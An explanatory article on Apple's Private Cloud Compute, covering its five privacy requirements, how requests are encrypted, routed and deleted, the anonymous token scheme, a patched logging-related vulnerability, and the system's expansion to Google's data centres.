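# Apple's Private Cloud Compute: the June 2024 announcement and its five security requirements

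## What Apple announced in June 2024, and why

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's server system for artificial intelligence requests too demanding for a phone, tablet or Mac to handle alone. Apple announced it on 10 June 2024, at its Worldwide Developers Conference, as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of operating-system features that rewrite and summarise text, make images and carry out tasks in apps. In a press release that day, Apple (2024) promised that PCC would use a person's data only to fulfil the request and would never store it, so that nobody, including Apple, could access it. It also said that independent experts would be able to verify this.

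Apple published the technical case the same day on its security research site, in *Private Cloud Compute*. Five teams wrote it: Security Engineering and Architecture, User Privacy, Core Operating Systems, Services Engineering, and Machine Learning and AI. They called it an initial technical overview and promised a more in-depth account once PCC was available in beta. In October 2024, Apple released a security guide and a set of research tools, which it announced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

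### Why the server has to read the request

Apple prefers to process personal data on the user's device, where there is no central store to attack. It protects the most sensitive data that goes through its servers with end-to-end encryption, in which only the devices at either end hold the keys. With iMessage, for example, Apple carries the messages but cannot read them.

That arrangement works for messages because the server only has to pass them on. But for inference, which means running a trained model on a request to produce an answer, a large model needs the actual words of the request and often personal material alongside them. Encryption can protect the request on its way to the data centre, but the text has to become readable somewhere inside. On its current privacy page, Apple describes a cryptographic protocol called Private Information Retrieval that lets a phone fetch a ready-made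 picture from a database without revealing what it looked up. Such a lookup is much simpler than having a large model reason over someone's email.

So the question is what happens to the readable text, and Apple had three complaints about how cloud AI services usually treat it.

Apple first argued that promises about data are hard to check and hard to keep. If a provider says it does not log certain user data, researchers generally cannot verify that. A new version of the service might add routine logging that accidentally captures sensitive data. Engineers troubleshooting a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic across servers and often removes its web encryption, might also end up recording thousands of requests indiscriminately.

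Users also cannot tell what software a server is running, and providers often treat the details as proprietary. Even if a provider published its source code, a phone or browser would have no widely deployed way to confirm that the server runs that code unmodified. Apple concedes later in the post that specialised mechanisms for this exist, naming Intel's SGX and Amazon's Nitro, so its complaint is about common practice.

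The last complaint is that it is very hard to limit what administrators do once they have access to a server. AI services are complex and expensive, and engineers monitor them constantly. During an outage, those engineers can usually open a remote shell, a command line with broad control over the machine. Even well-designed rules about who may open one do little to restrict what that person does next. Apple gives the example of an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage and copies user data in the process. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

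All of this can happen with an honest provider, through a careless update or a stolen password. Apple compares the cloud with the iPhone, where the owner controls the device, researchers can inspect the hardware and software, and Apple keeps no special access (for example, it cannot disable or guess a phone's passcode). PCC is an attempt to give a server the same properties.

### What a PCC node is

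A PCC node is one server in the system. In the 2024 design, each node used Apple's own chips and ran a cut-down, hardened operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Requests are decrypted only on the nodes. Apple's trust boundary includes only the components that may see decrypted user data. Everything else in the data centre, including the load balancers, is outside that boundary and doesn't have the decryption keys.

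Each node contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor also found in iPhones. It holds the decryption keys, which the rest of the machine cannot extract. Secure Boot and code signing let the node start and run only software that Apple has approved.

Even with all of that, the user would have to take Apple's word for what is on the server. Measurement and attestation address this. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of a piece of software, and it changes whenever the software does. An attestation is a signed statement, rooted in the node's hardware, that identifies the software the node is running. The user's device checks the attestation before it sends anything and encrypts the request only to nodes whose measurements match a release in a public log.

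### From the Notes app to the server

Apple said in 2024 that Apple Intelligence works out whether the device can handle a request and, if not, sends PCC only the data relevant to the task. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Hasso Plattner Institute, TU Darmstadt and IMDEA Networks, describes in more detail how a request reaches PCC. The researchers switched off some of a Mac mini's system protections and watched the messages that passed between its background programs while the Notes app summarised a text. They then confirmed on a research iPhone that iOS 26.2 used the same implementation.

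Notes passes the text to a background program called generativeexperiencesd, which receives such requests from all apps. Another program, modelmanagerd, selects either the local model or PCC. If the local model cannot do that type of task, the request goes to privatecloudcomputed, which checks the attestations of the available nodes and obtains credentials showing that the device may use the service. The device then encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the model's settings to the keys of the nodes it has validated. A node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the summary. Apple's design requires the node to delete the data then.

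Dittmar and colleagues also tried a range of features on macOS 15.4 to see which ones used PCC:

| Feature | On the device | On PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools | Proofread; rewrite; make friendly, professional or concise | Summarise; key points; list; table; custom instruction |
| Mail | Automatic preview summary | Summarise; smart reply |
| Images | Image generation; custom emoji (Genmoji); photo clean-up | None |

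The split between local and server processing is hard to guess. Rewriting a letter stayed on the Mac, while summarising the same letter would have sent it to a server. Of the Mail features the researchers tested, only summarise and smart reply used PCC, and the local model generated Mail's automatic previews. Their conclusion that all of a user's emails go to a PCC node once the user turns on Apple Intelligence therefore seems too strong.

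Their claims about user control are better supported. They found no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models, and nothing that tells the user when a request leaves the device. A user can turn on an "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" under Privacy & Security in the settings and export a file of the requests that PCC processed. The report helps someone who already suspects that a feature uses the cloud, but it does not stop the request from being sent.

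In July 2026, some features, such as generating shapes in Apple's office apps, began asking permission before sending data to Google Cloud, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features* by the Apple news site 9to5Mac. 9to5Mac connected the prompt with the expansion of PCC to Google's data centres. Cult of Mac disagreed. It compared the prompt to the warning Apple shows before a request goes to ChatGPT, and said it has nothing to do with the new Siri or Apple's own models. On either reading, the prompt covers a few features and is not a general notice that PCC is in use.

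### ChatGPT is a separate service

Apple announced its link to OpenAI's ChatGPT on the same day as PCC, and the two are easy to confuse. PCC runs Apple's models under Apple's software, while the ChatGPT extension sends the request to OpenAI. Apple (2024) said at the launch that users would be asked before any question, document or photo went to ChatGPT. According to the later page *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the extension is off by default. Once a user enables it, Siri asks before passing on a request, unless the user has turned off that confirmation or explicitly asked for ChatGPT.

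OpenAI then receives the request and any attachments, along with details such as the time zone, device type and general location, but not the user's IP address. If the user has not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train on the request and may store it only if the law requires it. If the user has signed in, OpenAI's own policies apply, and it may log requests and use them for training. Apple describes no attestation of OpenAI's servers, so users of the extension have to trust OpenAI to follow these rules, which is the kind of promise Apple criticized in 2024.

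More companies may join on similar terms. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that a developer found code in iOS 27 that would let Anthropic's Claude appear as a Siri extension in the same way as ChatGPT.

### The models and apps of 2026

The division between device and server has changed since the researchers made their list. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (joint statement, published by Google, 2026). The resulting family has five models, which Apple describes as custom-built in collaboration with Google.

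Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it needs Apple's more capable chips. The other three models run on PCC. AFM 3 Cloud is the general-purpose model, ADM 3 Cloud makes and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning and operating other software. Cloud Pro is the exception to the 2024 hardware design because it runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud.

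Google's help in building the models does not mean that its assistant answers the requests. An Apple executive quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) said the models for Apple's own chips were trained on proprietary data and then refined using outputs from Gemini. For privacy, where a model runs matters more than whose outputs helped train it, and the companies said in their joint statement that Apple Intelligence would stay on Apple devices and PCC.

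Apple has since moved image generation from the device to PCC. In 2024 Apple said that its image-making app, Image Playground, created every picture on the device, so users could make as many as they liked. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced a new version whose model runs on PCC, with daily limits on use, so the descriptions users type now leave the phone. Apple (2026) explained at the launch of the rebuilt Siri that it uses models both on the device and on PCC. These changes are part of iOS 27, which Apple released to the public on 14 September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026).

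Under iOS 27, other companies' apps can now also call the PCC model through an official interface. Apple previously reserved access for its own software, so Dittmar and colleagues had to disable two of macOS's protections to send their own prompts. Apple (2026) offers developers access at no cloud cost if they belong to its Small Business Program and their apps have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads in total. In a conference session for developers, Apple (2026) showed that they can move an app from the local model to PCC by changing one line of code. The server model accepts about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, compared with 4,000 to 8,000 for the local one. Each user has a daily allowance tied to their iCloud account, and a paid iCloud+ plan raises it.

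In these apps the developer selects the model, whereas modelmanagerd selects it for Apple's own features. PCC's protections cover only the server's side of the exchange, not what an app does with the text before sending it or with the answer afterwards.

### The five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC in its June 2024 post. When it extended the system to Google's data centres two years later, it wrote in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the requirements "remain exactly the same". Apple's wording also implies how a system could fail each requirement.

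1. Stateless computation on personal user data. PCC may use the data in a request only to answer that request, must not let anyone but the user see it even during processing, and must keep none of it once the answer has gone back. A prompt that survived in a log or a debugging file would break this requirement, as would an engineer reading one while the model worked on it. Apple does allow itself to record the approximate size of a request, the feature involved and the time taken, which it says it does not link to the user's account.

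2. Enforceable guarantees. Technical limits have to secure the privacy of the data, and it must be possible to analyse every component on which that privacy depends. If users' privacy hung on someone remembering to leave logging off on a load balancer, PCC would fail here even if nobody ever turned the logging on.

3. No privileged runtime access. Apple's staff must have no interface that gets around the privacy protections, even in a severe outage, and no means of adding one while the system runs. A remote shell that exposed user data would be a breach whether or not anyone had used it, and so would a way to load extra debugging software onto a live node.

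4. Non-targetability. An attacker who wants a particular person's data should have to attempt a broad attack on the whole of PCC, of a kind that Apple would probably detect. The failure would be an attacker who controls a node or two and can steer that person's requests to them. Someone who broke into one node and read whatever happened to arrive would not have broken this requirement, though they would have broken the rule that only the user can see the data.

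5. Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers must be able to check that PCC does what Apple promises, and that the software on the live servers is the same software they inspected. A node that passed a phone's checks while running code hidden from researchers would break it. Much of the rest depends on this requirement, because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget what it has read. The node's software has to do the deleting, and people outside Apple need to be able to examine that software.

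## Does the server forget the request and keep staff out?

Stateless computation, enforceable guarantees and no privileged access all depend on the same parts of a PCC node. Some of the protection comes from hardware and some from ordinary software that has to work correctly. The balance changes as a request moves from the phone to the node and back.

### The device encrypts the request

Apple says the device encrypts the request with one key, then encrypts that key so that only the nodes the device has checked can recover it, using the private keys in their Secure Enclaves.

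The load balancers and gateways that pass a request along can read only limited routing information, such as which model the request needs. If an engineer turned on full logging at a load balancer, the accident Apple had warned of in other cloud services, the log would record the requests in encrypted form.

That protection ends when the node decrypts the request, and privacy then depends on what the node does with the readable text. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review that the security consultancy published in the week of the announcement, considered whether Apple could have avoided decryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but in 2024 it was still far too slow for large models at Apple's scale. Filtering every personal detail out of a prompt before the model reads it is also nearly impossible.

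### Only approved programs can run

Apple signs a list, called a trust cache, of the programs that may run on a node and approves it for that specific machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list when the node starts, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The model files get the same protection against tampering as the code.

The rule also forbids just-in-time compilation, in which a program writes new machine code as it runs. Trail of Bits explained that a lot of AI software is written in Python, which is slow, and uses just-in-time compilation to make up the speed. Apple's own training framework builds on JAX, a library that relies heavily on it. But just-in-time compilers have a long record of flaws that let attackers run their own code. Apple avoided them on PCC by writing new model-serving software in Swift, which is compiled before it runs.

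Trail of Bits thought this should also block two attacks that its staff had demonstrated on other AI systems. One hid a backdoor in an extra library that Microsoft's ONNX Runtime loaded along with a model. The other, Sleepy Pickle, used features of Python to swap a model's weights (the numbers set during training) as the model loaded.

Hardware enforces the list of programs Apple has approved, but an approved program can still have bugs, and an attacker who exploits one can do whatever that program is allowed to do. Apple sandboxes each program to limit what it can reach. It also uses pointer authentication, a processor feature that makes it harder to hijack a running program by corrupting the addresses it uses. The software that receives and dispatches requests is written in Swift, a memory-safe language, which stops a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. A separate process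 does the first reading of each request, so an attack hidden in a malformed request would start out with little access.

Trail of Bits pointed out that Swift probably covers only the code on the main processor, while most of the model's computation runs on a graphics processor. Apple would probably write the code for that processor in Metal, its graphics programming framework, which does not enforce memory safety.

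Earlier in 2024, Trail of Bits had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in several makers' graphics processors that let one program read data left behind by another. An attacker who shared a processor with a victim could use it to read a language model's answers to the victim. Nvidia's processors were never affected, but Apple's M2 chip was still vulnerable in June 2024. Trail of Bits expected PCC to have similar leaks after more established makers of AI hardware had fixed theirs.

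Trail of Bits made this prediction from Apple's blog post, before any PCC code was available, and did not show that PCC nodes had the flaw. An attacker would first need to get their own program onto a node, which the trust cache is meant to prevent, and would then have no easy way to choose whose requests arrived. The objection still matters because it concerns a part of the node where Apple's argument from Swift does not apply. The hardware for the hardest requests has since changed, as AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors.

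### The node deletes the data

Once the node has returned an answer, Apple promises to keep nothing, and it has three mechanisms for this:

- The inference process deletes the data belonging to a request when it finishes.
- The node periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data, in case the deletion missed something.
- The Secure Enclave picks new random encryption keys for the node's data storage at every restart and does not save the old ones. Anything written to that storage before the restart is still physically there, but nobody can decrypt it.

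Only the storage keys give a hardware guarantee, and they take effect only at a restart. Until then, the user depends on the software to delete the data after the reply. If a bug left a copy of a prompt in memory, recycling should clear it fairly soon, but Apple's post says only that this happens "periodically." If the bug wrote the prompt to storage instead, the prompt could stay readable until the node restarted, and the post gives no schedule for restarts.

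Dittmar and colleagues tested from outside whether the server forgets requests. In experiments between December 2025 and early March 2026, they found that the model's replies did not depend on what the same user had sent before. This is good evidence against a service that remembers earlier conversations and uses them in its answers. The test can't detect a server that saves a copy of a request but never uses it, because the replies would look the same.

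### What staff can do and see

On an ordinary server, an engineer could log in and read a prompt while the model worked on it. Apple built the node's software without remote shells, interactive debugging, or the usual tools for inspecting a running system. No one can turn on Developer Mode on the node either; on an iPhone, that setting allows software still in development to run.

Even if an engineer had a shell, the trust cache would stop them from loading new programs. Apple removed the shell as well because open-ended access, even with only approved programs, would give an attacker many ways to look for a weakness. The trust cache also prevents anyone from adding a shell while the node is running.

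Apple needs some information from its servers to keep them working. PCC doesn't include general-purpose logging, which would let any program record any text, including people's prompts. Only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave a node, and only after several independent layers of review. A program called splunkloggingd filters what goes out, and Apple published its source code in October 2024.

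The limits on logs are weaker than the ban on shells. A researcher can confirm that the software has no shell by inspecting it, but whether the logs are harmless depends on Apple's reviewers choosing the right fields and on the filter and its settings working as intended.

These limits also make the service less reliable. Trail of Bits noted that Apple was giving up some ability to monitor its own service. For example, Apple probably has more trouble detecting drift, which happens when people's requests gradually stop resembling the data a model learned from and its answers get worse. Engineers usually spot drift by studying the requests. PCC's metrics seem meant for keeping servers running, and a node can be fast and error-free while its model gives poor answers.

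Troubleshooting must be slower too. If the existing metrics don't explain a fault, engineers cannot log in to investigate or load a new tool onto the live node. They would need to reproduce the fault elsewhere or release new node software with an extra metric.

### The same rules in Google's data centres

Since June 2026 some requests have gone to machines in Google's data centres, so Apple now has to keep out Google's staff as well as its own. These nodes run inside confidential virtual machines, which use features of Intel and Nvidia chips to isolate a workload's memory from whoever operates the computer. Apple says it does not rely on that isolation alone, partly because people with privileged access to the host computer might get around it through side channels, such as the timing of operations. It therefore bans privileged access to the whole machine, from the firmware and Google's host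 system up to the application.

The other protections resemble those on Apple's chips. A separate process reads incoming network data, and the node frequently replaces the inference software shared across requests. The keys are in a separate confidential virtual machine isolated from outside input, whereas Apple's own nodes would use the Secure Enclave. Apple's announcement does not mention an equivalent of the storage keys that change at every restart.

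Apple also said that the Google nodes would move gradually towards the full set of protections during the summer preview. Early users of the new features were therefore using nodes with only some of the protections, and Apple did not say in the announcement which ones were missing.

### Does Apple train on the requests?

In 2024, Trail of Bits raised a more basic objection, that PCC can be stateless only if Apple uses it for inference and never for training. A model retains traces of its training data in its weights, so a server that trained on people's requests would keep traces of those requests even if it deleted every file. Removing the traces afterwards is an unsolved research problem, and querying a model cannot prove that they are gone. Apple's post discussed only inference but did not rule out training later. Trail of Bits said the big question was whether Apple would train on people's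 requests, and advised people not to share personal details with such systems if it did.

In a statement dated 1 January 2026 about its training data, Apple (2026) said that it does not use its users' private personal data or their interactions to train its foundation models, the large general models behind Apple Intelligence.

The same statement has an exception for people who choose to share Device Analytics. Apple may collect aggregate trends from them, including trends in the content that Apple Intelligence processes, to improve the service. Apple says its techniques keep it from collecting any individual's data, and it repeated this on its privacy page in September 2026. Users can turn the sharing off in their device's settings. Judging by the name, the device seems to report this information, so PCC's restrictions on what may leave a node would not apply to it.

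Most companies' statements about training are purely policy, and customers can't check them, but Apple's has some technical backing. To train on requests, Apple would have to extract the text from the nodes or run the training there, and the published design allows neither. Apple would need new node software, which would have to appear in the public log before phones would send requests to nodes running it. Apple could still change its policy, but it would have trouble doing so secretly.

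### A flaw in the startup program

The security company Sentry reported the most serious public finding against these protections so far in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), published on 31 July. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies the finder as Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder and chief technology officer. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-20685.

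It was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a node starts. This program fetches the node's configuration, then downloads and unpacks the software bundles it lists. It runs as root, can write almost anywhere in the node's storage, and does its work before the services that enforce the node's normal rules start.

Selmanaj found a path traversal, a well-known type of bug, in darwin-init. An archive gives a name and location for each file, and a malicious archive can give locations outside the folder where the files belong. Darwin-init did not check for this. Two other safeguards might have caught the malicious archive, but in the published source code the function for validating this part of the configuration was empty, and the check of each bundle's fingerprint was optional. An attacker who supplied the configuration could leave the fingerprint out.

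The attacker could then place files of their choice on the node as root, and those files remained when the node finished starting up and began normal work. The last stage of startup restarts the ordinary programs but presumably not the Secure Enclave, which would explain why the change of storage keys did not wipe the files.

Selmanaj used the flaw to add a settings file for splunkloggingd, the program that filters the node's logs. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the program starts when it finds such a file, and the planted one made it send the node's telemetry (routine reports on its activity) to a server that Selmanaj controlled. The trust cache had nothing to block because Apple's own approved program sent the data and no new code had to run.

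The telemetry included the app that made each request, the type of task, request identifiers and information about device groupings. It also included timings, and token counts for the prompt and the answer, which indicate roughly how long each was. Apple's source code reportedly marks some of this as information that should not appear in public logs.

The text of prompts and answers apparently stayed private. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says so, but it is an automated news summary and so a weak source. Cyber Security News lists only metadata among the exposed items, which also suggests this.

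Nobody has reported an attack on real users. Selmanaj worked only in the Virtual Research Environment, Apple's simulated node for researchers, where the tester controls the configuration. On a live node, an attacker would have to deliver a malicious configuration to the machine as it started. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, describes the attacker as someone "in a privileged network position". That description fits a rogue employee or an intruder inside the data centre's network much better than a stranger on the internet. The $150,000 reward equals Apple's published maximum for exposing user data from such a position.

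Apple fixed the bug in PCC release 5E290.3 by improving file path validation. The record is dated 18 May 2026, more than two months before Sentry published its account. Apple classed the flaw as an information disclosure, with a severity score of 6.5 out of 10.

The flaw most clearly broke Apple's requirement for enforceable guarantees. Apple had specified that collecting metrics and error logs must not undermine privacy, but the logging system itself leaked the data. The flaw also broke the rule that only the user may see the data in a request, at least if the choice of app and the length of a prompt count as personal data. These details can be revealing, since a request from a therapy app is sensitive even without its text.

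It is less clear whether the attack violated the requirement of no privileged runtime access. The attacker wrote the files during startup and added no software to a running node. Still, someone with inside access could then watch live node activity that Apple had meant to keep from its own staff.

The flaw also exposed a weakness in attestation. Cyber Security News reports that a node's attestation covered its approved software but not the files in writable storage that could change how that software behaved. A user's phone could not have detected the tampering and would have sent requests to the node as usual. MITRE's record describes only the path check as fixed, so it is unclear whether Apple has also extended attestation to those files. If it hasn't, the phone could also miss tampering through another bug that let an attacker write to the same storage.

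## Can an attacker single out one user?

Apple's fourth requirement, non-targetability, is meant to protect users even if someone breaks into a PCC node. Apple considers a capable attacker who might tamper with a server on its way to the data centre, or get into the building, defeat some of the chip's protections and read data while the node is processing it. Apple tries to make such an attack too expensive and too conspicuous to repeat across many nodes. An attacker who breaks into only a few nodes should be unable to choose whose requests reach them.

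In an ordinary web service, every application server holds credentials for the whole user database. An attacker who breaks into one server can look up any user, including those who aren't using the service at the time. A PCC node has no such database, so an attacker who breaks into one can read only the requests it receives. Much of the design therefore concerns how requests are routed to nodes.

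### Checking the hardware

During manufacture, Apple records and takes high-resolution images of each node's components, then seals the node and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the node again at the data centre, comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. If the node passes, Apple issues a certificate for keys tied to an identifier in the node's Secure Enclave. Users' devices don't send data to any node that lacks a valid certificate, so an attacker can't simply plug in their own server.

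Apple signs these certificates in batches, sometimes for thousands of nodes, in a formal procedure it calls a ceremony. Staff from three separate teams must take part, and each node must pass five checks. The machines that hold the signing keys stay offline, and the ceremony software confirms that they have issued no certificates outside these ceremonies. A single corrupt employee should therefore be unable to certify a doctored server.

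Apple commissions audits of this process and publishes the results every quarter as SOC 3 reports, a standard way to report whether a company's internal controls worked. The latest report Apple listed in July 2026 covers 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The auditor, Ernst & Young, concluded that Apple's controls over provisioning (preparing and certifying nodes) were effective throughout that period.

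The audit did not assess the performance or integrity of the AI service. It also left out the controls at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, three companies that provide physical security for PCC hardware in shared data centres. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year, but Ernst & Young did not test their access lists, cameras or electronic locks. This is a significant gap if the attacker is trying to reach the machines. The report is intended only for Apple, members of its Security Research Device Program and its enterprise customers, and nobody else may rely on it under its terms.

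### How a request finds a node

The hardware checks could miss a careful attack on one or two nodes. Apple defends against this with what it calls target diffusion, which means routing requests so that nobody can steer a particular person's requests to a chosen node.

A request first goes through an OHTTP relay, a server run by an outside company. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, name Cloudflare and Fastly among the operators. The relay sees the sender's IP address but can't read the request. Apple's load balancer doesn't see the address, only the routing information and a single-use credential that shows the sender may use PCC without identifying them. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, this hides the address from Apple only if Apple and the relay operator don't exchange information about addresses.

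The device asks the load balancer for nodes and gets back a list of those most likely to be free. It then encrypts the request so that only the nodes on that list can read it. A compromised node that isn't on the list can't decrypt the request, even if the attacker obtains a copy. The load balancer has no information about who is asking, so an attacker who controls it still can't deliberately add a compromised node to one person's list.

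### A worked example

Suppose PCC has 10,000 nodes, an attacker controls one of them, and the device encrypts each request to 20 nodes chosen uniformly at random (these numbers are illustrative and do not come from Apple). The chance that the attacker's node can decrypt a given request is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. If a user sends 100 requests, each to a new random set of nodes, the chance that the attacker's node can decrypt at least one is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%.

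The node also has to receive the request. Suppose the load balancer sends each request to just one of its 20 nodes, again at random. The broken node then receives a given request with a probability of 0.01%, and at least one of the 100 with a probability of about 1%. The 18% figure applies to an attacker who can also copy the encrypted traffic. Both figures rise quickly as the attacker breaks more nodes:

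| Broken nodes (of 10,000) | Can decrypt at least one of 100 requests | Receives at least one of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1% |
| 15 | 95% | 14% |

An 18% chance of exposure is not negligible, but the attacker can't raise it for a particular person, such as a journalist. If a million people each sent 100 requests, the broken node could decrypt at least one request from about 180,000 of them, and the journalist would probably not be among them. To be fairly sure of getting the journalist's requests, the attacker would have to break more nodes, and each additional physical attack costs money and risks discovery.

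In practice, the load balancer prefers nodes that are likely to be free, so a broken node that always reported itself idle might get onto more lists. Requests are also not always independent. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published policies, had captured the contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide by August 2026. The list includes an agent that holds a conversation over a persistent connection, and a system in which nodes check other nodes on the device's behalf. If all the messages in a conversation go to the same node, a broken node would reach fewer people but see more of what each of them wrote. If a task involves several nodes, at least one of them is more likely to be broken.

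### When the prompt gives the user away

Target diffusion keeps the user's identity out of the routing information, but the prompt often contains it. A request to summarize an email, for example, usually includes the names of its sender and recipients.

An attacker with a broken node could therefore search all incoming data for a person's name. This wouldn't bring the target's requests to the node, but the attacker would recognise them if they came. The search would also find other people's requests about the target, such as a colleague's summary of a shared email thread. In the example, if 1,000 requests from various people mentioned the target, the broken node would have about an 86% chance of being able to decrypt at least one. Apple's requirement is about steering requests, so it would still hold, but a well-known person would have less protection than one would expect from the 18% figure.

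### If the load balancer is compromised too

Apple also considered an attacker who has compromised a node and fully controls the load balancer. Such an attacker could put the compromised node on every list and collect far more requests. To pick out one person by IP address, they would also have to compromise the relay.

Apple says the choice of nodes is "statistically auditable", which should mean that a node on far too many lists would stand out. Trail of Bits doubted this, arguing that an attacker with that much control should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditors take their measurements at the network level. Apple's 2024 description of target diffusion doesn't say where the measurements come from, so it doesn't answer the objection.

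Trail of Bits also suggested that side channels might leak enough information for someone who controlled the load balancer to identify a user. It thought the cost would deter anyone but a state. That is only partly reassuring, because Apple wants the requirement to hold against "exceptionally sophisticated attackers", a description that most obviously fits states.

### The tokens that replace a login

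PCC is expensive to run, so Apple uses two kinds of token to limit each person's use without recording who sent what. A device first proves to Apple's Identity Service that it is eligible and receives a long-lived token, issued for that user and device. The device then presents this token, through the relay, to a separate service that returns a batch of one-time tokens. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, long-lived tokens lasted for days and one-time tokens for about 12 hours.

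The device attaches a one-time token to the outside of each encrypted request, where Apple's gateway can check it. It puts the long-lived token inside the encrypted request, where only the node can read it.

Blind signatures keep the Identity Service from recognising a token it has issued. In simplified form, the device represents its token as a number m, picks a random number r and sends m·r^e, where e is part of the service's public key. The service applies its private key d, which gives m^d·r. The device divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on m, which the service never received. The arithmetic is modulo a large number that is also part of the public key. The service can identify which device asked for a signature, but can't match that device to the token when the token is used later.

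Dittmar and colleagues swapped and altered the tokens stored on their own Macs to see which requests the servers accepted. They found one problem that affects privacy. Each one-time token contains a number that the device computes by hashing the long-lived token together with a random value called a salt. Anyone who holds the long-lived token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the calculation to confirm that the tokens belong together, and so work out which requests came from the same device.

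Apple limits the damage by supplying all three parts only to the node that processes the request. Even without the salt, a broken node could link requests from the same device by comparing the long-lived tokens in the requests it decrypts, but it would need at least two requests from that device while the token was valid. In the worked example, the chance that one broken node could decrypt two or more of a user's 100 requests is about 1.7%. Linking requests doesn't by itself reveal the user's name, but a signed email in one request would identify the author of the others.

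Their other findings mainly affect Apple's ability to prevent abuse:

- The servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times.
- They accepted tokens from another Mac, even when the long-lived token came from one machine and the one-time tokens from the other. Apple's documentation had said that PCC verifies that the two belong together.
- They accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The published source code includes a signature check, but Apple apparently hadn't turned it on.

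None of these lets anyone read another person's prompts. A sender needed a valid one-time token, and the servers rejected expired ones. The missing signature check could matter more later. Apple included the long-lived token in requests so that it could act against abusers in future, and a forged token might let them avoid that.

Zhou and colleagues showed how an ordinary user could be harmed because tokens are not tied to a device. Malware on a Mac could steal the tokens if the user approved a prompt or the malware bypassed it, and the thief could then use up the victim's daily allowance from another machine. This would limit the victim's access to the service but would not expose their prompts. However, a thief who also controlled a compromised node could use the stolen long-lived token to recognise the victim's requests there. Malware already on the Mac would probably have easier ways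 to read the same text.

Apple thanked Dittmar and colleagues and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and the checks unchanged. It did more about token theft, paying Zhou and colleagues a bounty, assigning the flaw an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue and moving the tokens to more restricted storage in macOS 26.2. They found that the new storage made theft harder but still possible, and wrote in April 2026 that Apple was working on further patches.

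They argue that a full fix must bind each token cryptographically to its rightful user. Apple would have to do that without giving its servers a fixed identifier for each device, or users would lose the anonymity the tokens were designed to provide.

### PCC on Google Cloud

The PCC nodes in Google's data centres run on hardware that Apple neither builds nor owns. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by two Google engineers (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), describes what each company supplies. Google's Titan chip checks the integrity of the machine and its startup process. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a workload's memory on the main processor, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing does the same on its Blackwell graphics processors. Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the host software, which outsiders can inspect.

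Apple added two checks because it has to trust more suppliers. One is an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, kept so that nobody can secretly add another machine. Apple describes the ledger as cryptographically verifiable but did not say whether the public can read it, or whether the Google machines go through the same component imaging and sealing as Apple's own servers.

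The other check concerns components that an attacker could use to extract user data. Their software attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware, with its built-in keys, on which all later checks depend. An attestation forged with one vendor's stolen signing keys would still fail against the other vendor's root of trust.

Adding vendors makes an attestation harder to forge but gives an attacker more places to look for a leak. An attacker has to defeat two vendors to fake an attestation for one of these components, but may need to defeat only one to read data through a flaw in the processor's isolation, because the attestation would still be accurate if the right software were running on the flawed chip. Apple's own nodes depend on fewer companies, but they lack a second vendor's check on Apple's hardware.

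The cryptography can show which software a machine is running, but not that its chips have no exploitable flaws. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the result as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data.

The article also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government demanded something of Google that it could not demand of Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable prompts or decryption keys to hand over, and it can't substitute its own software because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. But a government could perhaps compel Google to give it access to the building and machines. The government would then be the physical attacker in Apple's threat model, so the answer to Sandhu's question depends on how well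 the hardware resists tampering.

The number of Google nodes also affects non-targetability. InfoQ notes that the companies have not disclosed the capacity or the regions. If the worked example had 1,000 nodes instead of 10,000, an attacker with one broken node would have a 2% chance of being able to decrypt a given request, and an attacker with 100 would have a chance of about 87%. The routing information shows which model a request needs, so an attacker who controlled the load balancer could also tell which requests were for the hardest tasks, though not who sent them.

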